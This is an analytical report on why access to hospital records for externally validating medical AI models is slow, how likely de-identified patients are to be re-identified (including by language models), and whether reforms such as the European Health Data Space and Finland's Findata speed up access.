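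Patients' consent did not prevent long delays in a New Zealand project. *Time and cost of linking administrative datasets for outcomes assessment* (Shahbaz, Harding and colleagues, 2025) describes a request to eight government agencies for data on 859 people who had consented. The first data took between 96 and 854 days to arrive, and the whole process took two years and four months. One agency refused because it lacked the capacity. The researchers put the cost at NZ$20,827 (about US$12,700), mostly in agency fees, several of which they had to estimate. Their own recorded actions took only about 25 hours, not counting meetings, legal review and data preparation, so most of the delay was waiting.

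Other recent projects took similar amounts of time.

| Country and period | What researchers wanted | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2022–2023 | Totals on rare diseases from 17 university hospitals | 13 months for the studies as a whole |
| Germany and Italy, from 2022 | A joint calculation on patient records in Munich and Rome | 14 months from proposal to first calculation |
| Belgium, 2023–2024 | Health survey and genetic data linked to other records | 14 months from first ethics submission to last approval |
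| Ireland, 2024 | Anonymised maternity records | Typically 6 to 12 months |
| Australia, 2025 | Complex requests to organisations that hold health data | Up to 12 months, sometimes over two years |

The 17 German hospitals in *Secondary use of patient data within decentralized studies* (Zoch, Gierschner and colleagues, 2024) kept their records on site. *Privacy-friendly evaluation of patient data with secure multiparty computation* reports that Munich and Rome also did so, and that they had signed a cooperation agreement two years before the proposal. *From concept to approval* explains that part of the Belgian wait came from the team's own change of plan. The Irish and Australian figures are general estimates, from *Accessing Anonymised Data from Ireland's Maternal and Newborn Clinical Management System* and from interviews in *Attitudes towards data access and sharing health data for research*.

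Published delays are probably longer than typical ones, because few people write a paper about a data request that went smoothly. But teams that gave up rarely publish either.

### Why each extra hospital makes the wait longer

Suppose eight hospitals each have an 80% chance of approving a study within six months, and each decides independently. The chance that all eight do so is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

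The study therefore has only a 17% chance of starting on time with all eight. For that chance to be 80%, each hospital would need a 97% chance of approving in time. The same arithmetic applies inside a hospital. If three offices must approve the request, and each has a 93% chance of doing so within six months, the hospital's overall chance is about 80%.

Hospitals' decisions are somewhat correlated, because a badly written protocol slows all of them and one hospital's approval may make the next more likely to approve. The chance of getting all eight is therefore probably somewhat above 17%.

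A study of newborn sepsis at 19 hospital sites in 11 countries was slow to open between 2018 and 2020. According to *Challenges in the Implementation of the NeoOBS Study*, research approvals took an average of 3.5 months and contracts took 4.4 months. Thirteen sites opened in under seven months, but opening all 19 took about 18 months.

A validation study can start without the slowest hospitals. In the example, the chance that at least six of the eight approve in time is about 80%. But the slow hospitals may be the small ones with no research office, and a study that leaves them out provides little evidence of how well the model works in such places.

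Long waits also use up grants. Russek, Peltner and colleagues (2026), in *Toward the Use of Real‐World Data for Regulatory and HTA Decision‐Making*, draw on six EU-funded projects and conclude that data applications take too long for the length of the projects. They want funders to let projects delay their start until the data are nearly ready. If a team with a three-year grant waits 18 months for records, it has half its time left for the science, and its researchers' contracts keep running during the wait.

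### What American contract officials reported

For *Waiting for data* (2020), Mello, Triantis and colleagues interviewed American university officials who negotiate data use agreements. They describe their study as the first empirical investigation of the process. They spoke to 59 officials, according to Research Professional News' *Inefficiencies in crafting data use agreements are a bigger problem than 'overlawyering'*. Times Higher Education's *Academics frustrated by delays in releasing research data* (2020) reported that the officials came from nearly all of the country's 50 largest research universities.

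The officials described mundane problems, including inefficient procedures, requests with missing information and researchers who did not answer their messages. Organisations that supplied data often had little incentive to share it and did not know how universities work. Mello and colleagues concluded that these problems may cause more delay than the legal disagreements researchers often imagine. Research Professional News reported that the two biggest barriers were researchers' slow replies and the officials' own workload.

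Some disagreements were real. Mello told Times Higher Education that many companies insist on a right to withhold research findings, which universities generally cannot accept. Companies also routinely demanded expensive security for very low-risk data, and some researchers had to cancel projects because their universities could not provide it. Those cancellations are a cost of data protection, but the companies demanded more security than the risk justified.

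The interviews are limited as evidence about hospital records. The officials were partly explaining delays in their own offices, which gave them some reason to blame researchers, although they also admitted their own backlog. They handled economic and behavioural data as well as health data, and a hospital privacy officer might have attributed more of the delay to the law. The study also relied on interviewees' accounts of what caused the delays instead of timing each step. But its main finding is consistent with the experience in New Zealand, where the team sent 105 follow-up emails.

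### Caution beyond what the law requires

EMERSE is software for searching doctors' notes. Its network feature lets a researcher at one university check how many patients elsewhere match a search. The feature returns only a deliberately blurred count, and no patient information crosses the network. In *Identifying Barriers in Implementing EMERSE Network Functionality*, Hanauer, Brown and colleagues examined why five American universities that already had the software were not using this feature. Most of the universities had no clear process or person with authority to approve it, key committees met infrequently, and some staff were unusually nervous about sharing even blurred counts. Demand was also low, so people had little reason to seek approval. The study found no flaw in the feature's design, documentation or terms of use.

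In the United States, neither HIPAA nor the Common Rule requires a data use agreement for de-identified records. A hospital's own policy may require one, as *Can I have your data?*, a guide to sharing brain scans, points out. The NHS hospitals in the spinal fracture project also interpreted the same rules differently. All five asked for a data protection impact assessment, but one asked for nothing else while another asked for nine documents in total. The hospital that asked only for the assessment used a version that left out the question of whether the use of data was lawful.

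For *Exploring Data Governance for Data Sharing at the Swiss University Hospitals* (2025), Egli, Kiss Blind and Maurer interviewed staff who manage data access at five university hospitals. The hospitals that kept statistics rejected only a few per cent of requests. One hospital estimated that 90% of its governance work went into checking whether requests were complete, because researchers sent the wrong version of a protocol or could not specify which data they needed. A request could also stall after several rounds of changes without anyone refusing it.

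The low refusal rate leaves out everyone who could not apply. Most of the hospitals put their request form on an internal network, so an outside developer must first find a staff member to work with. Egli and colleagues could not establish which rule or principle this practice is based on. One hospital sometimes protects patients' consent more strictly than the law or the ethics committee requires. Requests from companies often go to the governance board or even the hospital's top management.

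Swiss data protection law does not cover anonymous data, yet such data caused some of the most difficult cases. A hospital can rely on the ethics committee's judgement for an ordinary research project, but when the data are anonymous it may have no outside authority to consult, and it alone must answer for the decision. A reform that moved more records outside privacy law could therefore make some hospitals more hesitant.

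A hospital's caution may be sensible even when it looks excessive to a developer. The Royal Free interpreted the law permissively when it gave patient records to DeepMind, and the regulator later found that the hospital had broken the law. Legislators also create much of the caution when they combine vague standards with large fines and no penalty for refusing to share records. Clearer rules might reduce this caution without weakening patients' protection.

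### Obstacles that have little to do with privacy

Hospitals may define the same outcome differently in their records. Many models predict whether chemotherapy will eliminate the tumour in triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive type of the disease. Some researchers define success by the breast alone, while others also count the lymph nodes. If chemotherapy clears the breast but leaves cancer in one node, the treatment has succeeded under the first definition and failed under the second. *The translational chasm in machine learning for triple-negative breast cancer* points out that a model trained on one definition cannot be directly tested against the other. This would still be true if both hospitals published all their data.

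Someone must also extract the information. *Substance-Related Acute Toxicity Deaths in Canada From 2016 to 2017* reports that staff needed about an hour to review each coroner's file on a drug-related death. At that speed, 10,000 files would take one person about six years. Hospital software can retrieve laboratory results much faster, but a model that needs a doctor's judgement about each patient may require someone to read each record. The Australian data holders blamed delays on scattered datasets, inconsistent requests and limited staff.

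Hospitals may also want to keep valuable records to themselves. The National Academy of Medicine's *Sharing Health Data* (2022) reports that American health systems hesitate to share with industry because they fear losing competitive advantage. A hospital with this fear can refuse on privacy grounds without mentioning money, so the reasons hospitals give for refusing are weak evidence of why they refused.

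Developers can also prevent an independent test, even at a willing hospital with well-organised records, by refusing to hand over the model or insisting on approving any publication. The University of Michigan could test Epic's sepsis model because it was already a customer, but a university that had not bought the model would have needed Epic's cooperation.

Even without secrecy, a hospital gains little from testing another team's model, because it does the work and the developer gets most of the credit if the model succeeds. The breast cancer review counted 394 studies that developed models and only 24 retrospective validation studies. *Real-world federated learning in radiology*, a practical guide, makes persuading hospitals to take part the first step of a project and suggests offering them scientific credit and a better model. Organisations that hold data want to spend as little time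 as possible on requests, according to *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions*, which describes access in the Netherlands. Each may also have its own committee and charge its own fee.

### Telling the causes apart

Lack of access to data cannot be the whole explanation for missing external tests. Even in intensive care, which has open databases, only about a third of the kidney injury studies included an external test, although some of the other models may have needed inputs that those databases lack. Free access clearly helps, since most of the external tests used public data.

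Delays also vary under the same law. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that OPTIMAM, a British bank of mammograms, takes 2 to 12 weeks from application to signed agreement, depending mainly on how much the applicant wants to change its standard contract. The NHS hospitals that needed 5 to 13 months for privacy sign-off were also subject to British data protection law. OPTIMAM had collected its images, obtained ethics approval and written its contract before receiving the application. The time therefore depends heavily on preparation, though someone had to do and pay for that work earlier.

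Contracts can also be slow in projects that don't need access to old records. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* reports that hospitals in a group of American trials of medical devices for children took nearly ten months on average to agree contracts, although an earlier study of other centres found a mean of 103 days. Trial contracts must cover injuries and payments that don't arise in a study of records, so the two are only loosely comparable. In *An investigation into the factors affecting investigator-initiated trial start-up in Ireland*, from 2020, almost a third of those surveyed said contracts had taken one to three years. Interviewees blamed the GDPR, but also poor communication and the difficulty of getting everyone together. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* reports that when NHS hospitals bought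 AI tools for chest scans, losing suppliers challenged the decisions and some trusts negotiated separately, which added several weeks.

The pandemic provides the best evidence on the other side. A 2024 independent review of British health data found that researchers could use data to study Covid-19 but not other conditions (HDR UK, *Independent review maps a route to transform the UK's health data system*). The records and their flaws were the same in both cases, but researchers had permission to use them only for Covid-19. The same limit led to the dispute over Foresight. The emergency also brought extra money and staff, but these cannot explain why researchers could not use data already available for Covid-19 to study another disease.

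An inexpensive experiment could directly test whether moving records is the main cause of delay. Researchers could send hospitals two versions of the same validation study, one asking for coded records and the other asking staff to run the model and return only totals, and record how many days each office took. If both versions took equally long, moving records could not be the main cause. Hospitals could also publish the dates when each office received and approved every request, which would show whether requests spend more time with lawyers or waiting for an analyst.

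### Who bears the cost

| Source of the burden | Large company | Start-up | Academic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirements | Employs privacy lawyers and spreads their cost over many products | Pays outside lawyers for its first study | Shares the university's lawyers and waits its turn |
| Hospitals' extra caution | Meets suspicion of its motives, but can negotiate with senior managers | Meets the same suspicion without a well-known name | Gains more trust, especially with a colleague inside the hospital |
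| Costs that would remain without privacy law | Can buy data and pay hospitals for staff time | May run out of money first | May run out of grant first |

Delay usually costs a start-up more than fees do. Suppose a company spends £50,000 a month and cannot sell its only product until a hospital has tested it. An 18-month wait would use up £900,000, so a £20,000 charge for technical support is minor by comparison. The company would have spent some of the £900,000 anyway, for example on improving the product. A large competitor can sell other products in the meantime, and may benefit if the delay keeps smaller rivals off the market.

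Start-ups often turn to universities for access and expertise, and many find them expensive. In interviews for *Principles of Industry-Academic Partnerships Informed by Digital Mental Health Collaboration*, one participant complained that university overheads made up half the cost of a project. Another said their company hired a private consultant instead because academic prices were far beyond its means. A consultant may know how to design a good study but usually cannot supply hospital records.

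Academic groups spend less on legal advice but lose more time. They also depend on personal contacts, because an outsider who wants Swiss hospital data needs an inside collaborator. A well-connected professor in Zurich can find one with a phone call, while a researcher in a country with few university hospitals may not know whom to ask.

Hospitals bear part of the cost and rarely include it in the charges they pass on. In the spinal fracture project, the hospital that asked the fewest questions also had a specialist on staff who set up the server at no extra charge. A hospital that has outsourced its radiology systems must pay a contractor to do the same work before anyone can run a test, regardless of what privacy law requires.

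## How likely patients are to be re-identified

Hospitals' caution is easier to justify if someone could realistically re-identify patients, meaning link records without direct identifiers back to the people they describe. Published figures range from less than one patient in 100,000 to almost everyone, mostly because researchers attacked different data and defined success differently.

### Measuring the risk

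The usual measure of re-identification risk starts with traits an outsider might already know, such as age, sex and area. If k people share these traits and the outsider knows nothing else, the chance of picking the right person is 1/k. That is 20% for a group of five and about 9% for a group of 11. The European Medicines Agency suggests 9% as the highest acceptable risk when drug companies publish clinical trial reports. The US Medicare agency withholds counts below 11 patients, and *PrivMeSA* (2026), a study of medical AI agents, adopted that rule as its threshold for re-identification.

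The average risk of re-identification can be much lower than the risk to some patients. Suppose a file of 1,000 patients has 990 in groups of 11 who share the same traits, and ten whose traits nobody else shares. An outsider who guessed once for each record would expect 990 ÷ 11 = 90 correct guesses from the groups and ten from the unique patients. The average risk is therefore 10%, but for those ten patients it is 100%. Group size also doesn't account for every harm. If all 11 people in a group have HIV, an outsider can learn their diagnosis without working out which record belongs to whom.

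A patient who is unique in a dataset may not be unique in the population. Suppose a hospital's file contains only one woman of 72 with pneumonia from a certain area, but 40 such women lived there that year and most went to other hospitals. A stranger trying to name the woman in the file would have a 1 in 40 chance of being right, but a neighbour who knew she had been in that hospital would find her record.

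To name a patient, someone must also have outside information, try to find a match and get it right. The Office for National Statistics recruited staff to try to identify people in the published results of the 2021 census. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) reports that 30 people took part in their spare time over three weeks and made 81 claims to have identified someone, of which 40, about half, were correct.

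### Matching newspaper stories to hospital records

Washington State used to sell a file of nearly all hospital stays in a year for $50. The file contained no patient names, but included ZIP codes, diagnoses, procedures and the name of the attending doctor. *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* (Sweeney, 2013) compared the file with newspaper stories containing the word "hospitalized", which often named a patient and described the accident or assault. Of 81 cases from 2011, 35 (43%) matched exactly one record. According to Data Privacy Lab's *Re-Identification of Washington State's Health Data*, a reporter then contacted patients to verify the matches.

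The 43% figure applies only to people in the news, but an employer or a lender may know the same kind of facts about someone. Washington State later restricted the fields that had made the matches possible, as Sweeney reports in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*.

Federal law does not require states to follow HIPAA when they release such files. *Risks to Patient Privacy*, which repeated the test in Maine and Vermont, cites a survey in which 33 states shared hospital data and only three of them removed identifiers to HIPAA's standard. Watson and colleagues report that 28% of the names in Maine's newspapers and 34% of those in Vermont's matched a single hospital stay before redaction, compared with 3.2% and 10.6% after redaction to HIPAA's 18-identifier standard. One in ten is still a high rate for people whose accidents made the news, so a hospital might reasonably remove more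 detail from such records than the standard requires.

Another study that Watson and colleagues cite, from the Buffalo area of New York, found that cross-referencing seven indirect identifiers could re-identify 0.88% of patients injured in road accidents, but only 0.0017% of all patients in the database. The accident patients' risk was about 500 times as high, largely because newspapers report crashes but rarely report illnesses such as pneumonia.

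### Why the published rates conflict

*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found 14 successful attacks, six of them on health data. The number of records was known for five of those six.

| Data attacked | Records correctly identified | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois cancer registry | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| American patient records, 2006 | 79% of 550 | 79% |
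| Canadian patient records, 2009 | 1 of 3,510 | 0.03% |
| American records that met the 18-identifier standard | 2 of 15,000 | 0.013% |
| Massachusetts insurance claims | 1 of 135,000 | 0.0007% |

The review's average for health data was 34%, with an interval from 0 to 74%. This is almost the same as the unweighted average of the five rates, so the rate for 20 cancer patients counts as much as the rate for 135,000 insured people. Pooling the records instead gives about 456 re-identified out of 154,000, or 0.3%. Neither figure measures a typical patient's risk. The Massachusetts attack, for example, aimed to find only the state's governor. It succeeded by using the date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code that appeared in both the claims file and a voter list that cost $20. Its low rate doesn't show how many other patients it could have found.

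Only the test with 2 matches in 15,000 involved health records that met a recognised de-identification standard. HHS commissioned it, and the researchers verified the matches. It is good evidence that the 18-identifier standard makes large-scale matching difficult, but it is a single test from before 2011, and it didn't include doctors' notes. El Emam and colleagues also had a commercial interest in the subject. They later disclosed, in *Correction* (2015), that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics and that all four worked as de-identification consultants.

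At the other extreme, Luc Rocher and two colleagues estimated in 2019 that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely a person who matches on every attribute is to be the right one, but they did not count how often an attacker has all 15 attributes with a name attached. Watson and colleagues point out that the attributes included full date of birth and ZIP code, which the 18-identifier standard removes.

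The two results are compatible. Almost everyone is unique in a file with enough detail, so a hospital cannot assume that a file is safe because it is large or incomplete. But a team that tried to match real people using only the few details the standard leaves in rarely succeeded.

### Language models and doctors' notes

A note without a name still contains clues about the patient. If it mentions that the patient is pregnant and loves dressage, she is a woman and probably not poor. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested how well a language model could use such clues, with 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at a New York hospital. They removed identifiers with a standard tool and trained a small model to guess six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and neighbourhood income, and the month and year of the note. They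 then calculated the chance that an attacker who matched these guesses to a patient list would pick the right person.

The best result was 0.34%, compared with 0.0091% for an attacker who always guessed the most common answer. The model identified the patient's sex more than 99.7% of the time. Its AUC for borough was 0.78 on notes without identifiers, 0.83 on the original notes and 0.59 on diagnoses alone. Removing the identifiers therefore removed little of the information about where patients lived.

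At a rate of 0.34%, about one guess in 300 is right, and the attacker would not know which one. The calculation also assumes that the attacker has the hospital's complete patient list and can train on notes from the same hospital. But the model was tiny by 2026 standards, and the calculation left out other knowledge, such as social media posts, that could narrow the search. Jiang and colleagues multiply their rate by the urban population of the United States to warn that more than 800,000 people could be exposed. For that to happen, someone would have to share notes on all of them, and an attacker would have to hold all the matching lists.

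Newer systems can also search the web. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes AI agents that can identify people from online profiles after researchers have removed names and other direct identifiers. People write those profiles for the public, and most patients publish nothing comparable about their hospital stays. But some discuss their illness on forums or raise money online for treatment, and using an agent to check thousands of such pages costs much less than paying a person to do it. *AgentDoxx* (2026) notes that earlier tests of text anonymisation considered only language models without web search, so their results may understate the risk.

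### How well software removes identifiers

The main measure of a removal tool is recall, the share of identifiers it finds. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, put the recall of the best tools at 97% to 99%. An Australian tool looked up each patient's name in the hospital's system before searching the notes, and it found every patient name.

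Even a good tool leaves something behind for many patients. If a patient's notes contain 40 identifiers and the tool finds each with a probability of 98%, the chance that it misses at least one is:

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55

More than half of such patients would therefore have an identifier left in their notes. Fewer could be re-identified, because a common first name such as "James" does not identify anyone in a large city, though an unusual surname might.

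De-identification tools also do worse on unfamiliar notes, much as diagnostic models do at unfamiliar hospitals. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found 39% of the names in nursing notes from another source, while simple dictionary tools found 97%. Ford and colleagues describe an early rule-based tool whose recall dropped from 97% to at most 76% in a new language. So a hospital needs to check a tool on a sample of its own notes before relying on it.

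Studies of newer tools based on large language models often report near-perfect results, but Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, found serious problems with reproducing them. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports identifiers missed by both the software and the human-marked answers used to score it, so the published recall of such tools can be too high.

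Some hospitals replace names with invented ones instead of blanks. If the tool misses a real name, readers cannot easily tell it from the invented ones. Ford and colleagues cite two studies in which readers, even clinicians reading their own notes, found it nearly impossible to pick out the real names.

Patients can still be recognised from the events in their notes after identifiers are removed or replaced. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which describes a tool that substitutes invented identifiers, warns that combinations of age, date and place can still single people out. Ford and colleagues give the example of someone released from prison on a particular day. They recommend keeping notes in a secure processing environment, where an attacker could not bring in a list of names to match, and they consider the remaining risk extremely low. Several of them work for organisations that run such environments,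 and their estimate concerns missed identifiers more than recognisable stories, but their reasoning about restricting access is sound.

### What trained models reveal

A model can also leak information about the records it was trained on. The milder leak reveals only that someone's record was in the training data, which still matters if every patient in the data attended an HIV clinic. In the more serious form, a language model repeats parts of a patient's notes.

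In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained an open language model on 378,035 notes from 26,948 family-practice patients, with the names left in. They chose patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, such as depression or HIV, then gave the model varying amounts of information about a patient and asked it to write a note.

With only public facts, such as age, sex and occupation, the model did no better than chance at revealing diagnoses. When the researchers supplied what an appointment reminder might show (the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the visit, the doctor and the location), about 96% of the generated notes included a passage copied from the patient's real notes. When a generated note mentioned the condition in question, the AUC for telling patients who had it from those who did not was 0.91 for abortion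 and 0.82 for HIV. The AUC was about 0.3 lower for similar patients outside the training data, so the model's output came mostly from memorized records rather than inference from age and sex.

When the model attributed an abortion to a patient, it was right 98% of the time. But about half of the test patients had had an abortion, compared with 7.7% in the training data. If the model made errors at the same rates on the training data, about 80% of these attributions would be right, which is still far too many for a model that anyone can download.

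The test was deliberately severe. Hospitals would normally remove names before training, and later training might stop a model from reproducing notes. About 36% of the copied text was standard wording, such as lists of normal findings. Ronaghi and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to recover names and illnesses from a smaller model trained on MIMIC notes, which largely failed. Model size and repetition may each explain part of the difference, because doctors often paste old text into new notes and models memorise repeated text more easily.

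The updates that hospitals exchange in federated learning can also reveal patient data. Ligeng Zhu and colleagues showed in 2019 that someone who sees an update calculated from a few images can sometimes reconstruct the images. An update based on thousands of patients reveals much less about each of them. In the Covid-19 project EXAM, the smallest hospital was therefore more exposed than the largest. Hospitals can reduce the risk by encrypting their updates so that the server sees only the total. Federated evaluation avoids this risk because no hospital sends updates.

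### What differential privacy costs

Differential privacy limits how much any result can depend on one patient. A hospital adds random noise, adjusted so that for any possible result:

probability with the patient's record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The hospital chooses ε (epsilon), which limits how much more likely including a patient can make any result. At an ε of 0.1, the increase is at most about 11%, so an outsider learns almost nothing about whether that patient was included. At 8, the limit is a factor of nearly 3,000, which is a weak formal guarantee, although the added noise may still defeat known attacks.

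The standard kind of noise changes a patient count by an average of 1/ε, or 10 patients when ε is 0.1, however large the group. If 200 of 1,000 patients had a complication, an error of 10 would change the rate from 20% to 19% or 21%. If 4 of 20 patients in a minority group had it, the same error could raise the rate from 20% to 70% or make the count negative. A hospital that published noisy validation results could therefore still report how well the model performs overall, but not whether it works for small groups.

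Training with differential privacy has a similar problem. Developers cap each patient's influence on the model before adding noise, and the cap most reduces the influence of unusual patients, whose records would otherwise change the model most. Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues found in 2021 that private models for X-rays and hospital deaths lost a lot of accuracy as the protection grew stronger, and that large demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on their predictions. Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024), who trained on more than 190,000 chest X-rays with weaker protection, found a small loss of accuracy and little sign that it mainly affected patients of a particular age or sex. A large imaging project may be able to use differential privacy without losing much accuracy, but a rare-disease project with 1,400 patients probably can't.

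### Comparison with ordinary breaches

Thieves who break into a hospital's main system don't need to re-identify anyone, because the records already have names on them. El Emam and colleagues note that HHS reported 252 large breaches from the end of September 2009 to the end of 2010, which exposed the records of more than 7.8 million patients. Ford and colleagues cite over 90 million records leaked or hacked from 2019 to 2021, mostly from internal servers and email. In 2024, an attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments, exposed data on about 190 million people.

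Ninety million records in three years is about one for every 11 Americans each year. At that rate, breaches would expose about 4,500 records a year at a hospital with 50,000 patients. If the hospital shared de-identified records of the same patients and a skilled team tried to re-identify them, the team would identify six or seven people at the success rate of the HHS test, or 170 at the rate that Jiang and colleagues calculated for notes.

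These numbers are only a rough guide, since breaches vary greatly from year to year and can expose the same person twice. Any risk from sharing records for research also adds to the existing risk. Judging by these numbers, though, the greatest danger in sharing seems to be an additional copy with names in it, such as one that a hospital sends to a contractor or releases under a waiver. Removing the names greatly reduces what a thief can use, although a determined expert could still identify a few patients.

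### What the lack of reported attacks can show

When Ford and colleagues published their review in February 2025, they knew of no one who had re-identified a patient from shared British health data or from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database. This is weak evidence that no secret attacks have happened, because a blackmailer or an insurer would not publish the result and the victim might never learn where the information came from. El Emam and colleagues repeat an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find customers in a cancer registry. Secret attacks could make the published success rates too low, but the rates could also be too high, because researchers have little reason to publish failed attacks and attackers may not bother with well-protected data.

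We can infer more from a lack of reports if victims of re-identification are likely to find out and speak up. Suppose each victim has a 2% chance of doing so. With 100 victims, the chance of hearing from none would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 1,000 victims, it would be practically zero. But if each victim had only a 0.1% chance of speaking up, the chance of hearing from none of the 1,000 would be about 37%. The lack of reports therefore makes widespread, visible harm unlikely, but there could still be hundreds of quiet cases.

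In March 2026, The Guardian reported that researchers had accidentally posted UK Biobank data online. One file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 participants. A volunteer gave the newspaper their month and year of birth and the details of a major operation, and a reporter found the volunteer's diagnoses using only that information, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026). The file included exact dates, which the American 18-identifier standard would have removed.

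UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, replied that in 14 years there had been no evidence of any participant being "unwillingly identified", and that this volunteer had supplied the matching information. Rocher and Morley answered in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that the test showed how few facts are needed to identify someone. Both points are correct. The case was not an attack, because the volunteer consented, but a relative or colleague could know the same two facts without asking the volunteer.

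In April, UK Biobank discovered participants' data for sale on a Chinese consumer website. The site removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. It banned the researchers and institutions responsible and suspended all access to its research platform. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in November that access would reopen in stages, with stricter checks on researchers and their institutions. UK Biobank's review also found "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" in research on re-identification, and proposed commissioning new studies that account for the next generation of AI models.

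## Whether access reforms speed up sharing and keep protection

UK Biobank made access harder after its leaks, but most current reforms aim to speed up access without causing more leaks. Some move decisions from hospitals to a public authority or replace repeated contracts and reviews with shared ones. Others change which data and activities the law covers. The most ambitious reforms are not yet law or do not yet apply, so the best evidence comes from Finland and from older, smaller changes to contracts and ethics review.

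### An application under the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space (EHDS) is an EU regulation that will require hospitals to release records for projects with a permit. It came into force in March 2025. Its rules on secondary use will apply from 26 March 2029 to most data, including hospital records, and from 26 March 2031 to genetic data, clinical trial data and a few other kinds, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space* (2026). The duty covers all existing electronic records, however old.

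Suppose the German company with the pneumonia model tries again in April 2029, after the Lyon hospital turned it away because the hospital had no analyst to spare. The company first searches a European catalogue of datasets. Every hospital must describe its data to a health data access body, the national authority that issues permits. The company finds suitable records in Lyon, Lisbon and Turku and fills in one application form for all three. The system forwards the form to France, Portugal and Finland, and each country decides separately.

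The company needs a permitted purpose, such as research, teaching or improving care. Only public bodies may use the records for public health work, policy-making or official statistics. The European Commission counts training and evaluating medical algorithms as research, so external validation should qualify. The Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)* lists marketing and decisions that could harm individuals among the banned uses, so an insurer, for example, could not use the records to raise someone's premium. Users also may not try to identify patients, and a company that does so risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

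An access body has three months to decide on a complete application. The hospitals then have three months to supply the data, and the body has two more to make them available:

3 + 3 + 2 = 8 months

The eight-month total rises to 14 if the body and the hospitals each take the three extra months they can use in difficult cases. Eight months would be much faster than the 17 to 20 months that four NHS hospitals needed to start using a tool for spinal fractures. It would be slower than OPTIMAM, the British mammogram bank, which takes 2 to 12 weeks to reach a signed agreement.

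Once the French body approves the application, the Lyon hospital extracts the thirty measurements and the outcome. Either the hospital or the access body replaces the patients' names with codes. The company gets coded records only if anonymous ones would not be enough, and it can work on them only in a secure processing environment. It uploads its model, runs the test and asks for the AUC and the calibration table. Staff check that these reveal nothing about any individual before releasing them. The company must publish its results within 18 months of finishing, which should make it harder to withhold poor results.

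Patients can opt out of secondary use and change their minds later. An opt-out affects only permits that the access body approves afterwards because, according to the European Commission, removing a patient halfway through a project would change the results and make it impossible to check the analysis. An opt-out also does not remove a patient's record if neither the hospital nor the access body can tell which record is theirs. Countries may let public bodies use opted-out patients' records for certain important purposes if those bodies cannot get the data in time by other means. A company testing its own product could not use this exception.

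### Small practices, foreign companies and repeated tests

The EHDS exempts organisations with fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million, unless a country includes them. Many GP practices are that small. A developer of a model for GPs may therefore have to test it mainly on patients of larger practices, who may live in different places and have different illnesses.

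Companies outside the EU can apply for an EHDS permit only if the Commission has formally recognised that their country gives EU applicants similar access to its own health data, or if their country joins the European network, which cannot happen before 2035. A company in Leeds may receive personal data from France under the GDPR, but that does not entitle it to apply for a permit. It would probably need a European subsidiary or partner.

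The permits also suit one-off tests better than monitoring. Only public bodies can get a permit that covers data hospitals have not yet collected, so a company that wants to check every year whether its model has become less accurate must apply every year. If each application takes eight months, the results will always be somewhat out of date. A hospital can avoid this delay by testing the model on its own patients.

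The records will not match in 2029 either. New record systems must support a common European format for patient summaries and prescriptions from that year, but they need not support one for laboratory results, scans and discharge reports until 2031. The regulation also provides for a label describing a dataset's quality, but the label is compulsory only if public money specifically funded the data collection. It is optional for ordinary treatment records, so the company may learn only after entering the secure environment that Lisbon's records use different units for creatinine or omit half the blood pressures.

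The Lyon hospital still has no analyst to spare, but it can no longer withhold data without risking a fine from an access body. The body may also charge the company for the hospital's work, but this money arrives one project at a time, which makes it hard for the hospital to hire someone. The European Commission forecasts that the whole scheme, including patients' access to their own records, will save €11 billion over ten years. Those savings depend on hospitals being able to do the work.

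### Finland's permit authority

Finland has used a similar system since 2020. Its law on the secondary use of health and social data created Findata, a national authority that issues permits for projects that combine data from several organisations. Researchers can now send one application instead of seeking approval from each hospital and registry separately.

The law gives Findata three months to decide, or six if the application is complicated, and then 60 working days to deliver the data. A straightforward request therefore takes about six months if Findata meets both limits. Under its early price list, a permit cost applicants from the EU €1,000, and Findata charged €115 for each hour its staff spent preparing the data. Sixty hours of preparation would have cost €6,900, in addition to the hospitals' extraction charges and rent for a secure environment. A company could easily afford this,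 but the cost might force a doctoral student to choose a different subject.

Applications piled up in Findata's first years, and researchers complained that the new system was slower and more expensive than the old one, at least for projects that had needed only one or two data sources. They also objected to having to work in approved secure environments. International teams usually want to pool their data for analysis, and some found it easier to leave Finland out.

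These complaints are a warning for the rest of Europe because Finland had unusually good conditions. It has 5.6 million people, national health registries going back decades, and a personal identity number that links a patient's records across hospitals. A larger country with a dozen incompatible record systems will find the same deadlines harder to meet. But Finland also shows that a permit system can give researchers a single decision on records from many organisations, which they could not easily get before. This could help a validation across ten hospitals a lot, though it does little for a study of one hospital.

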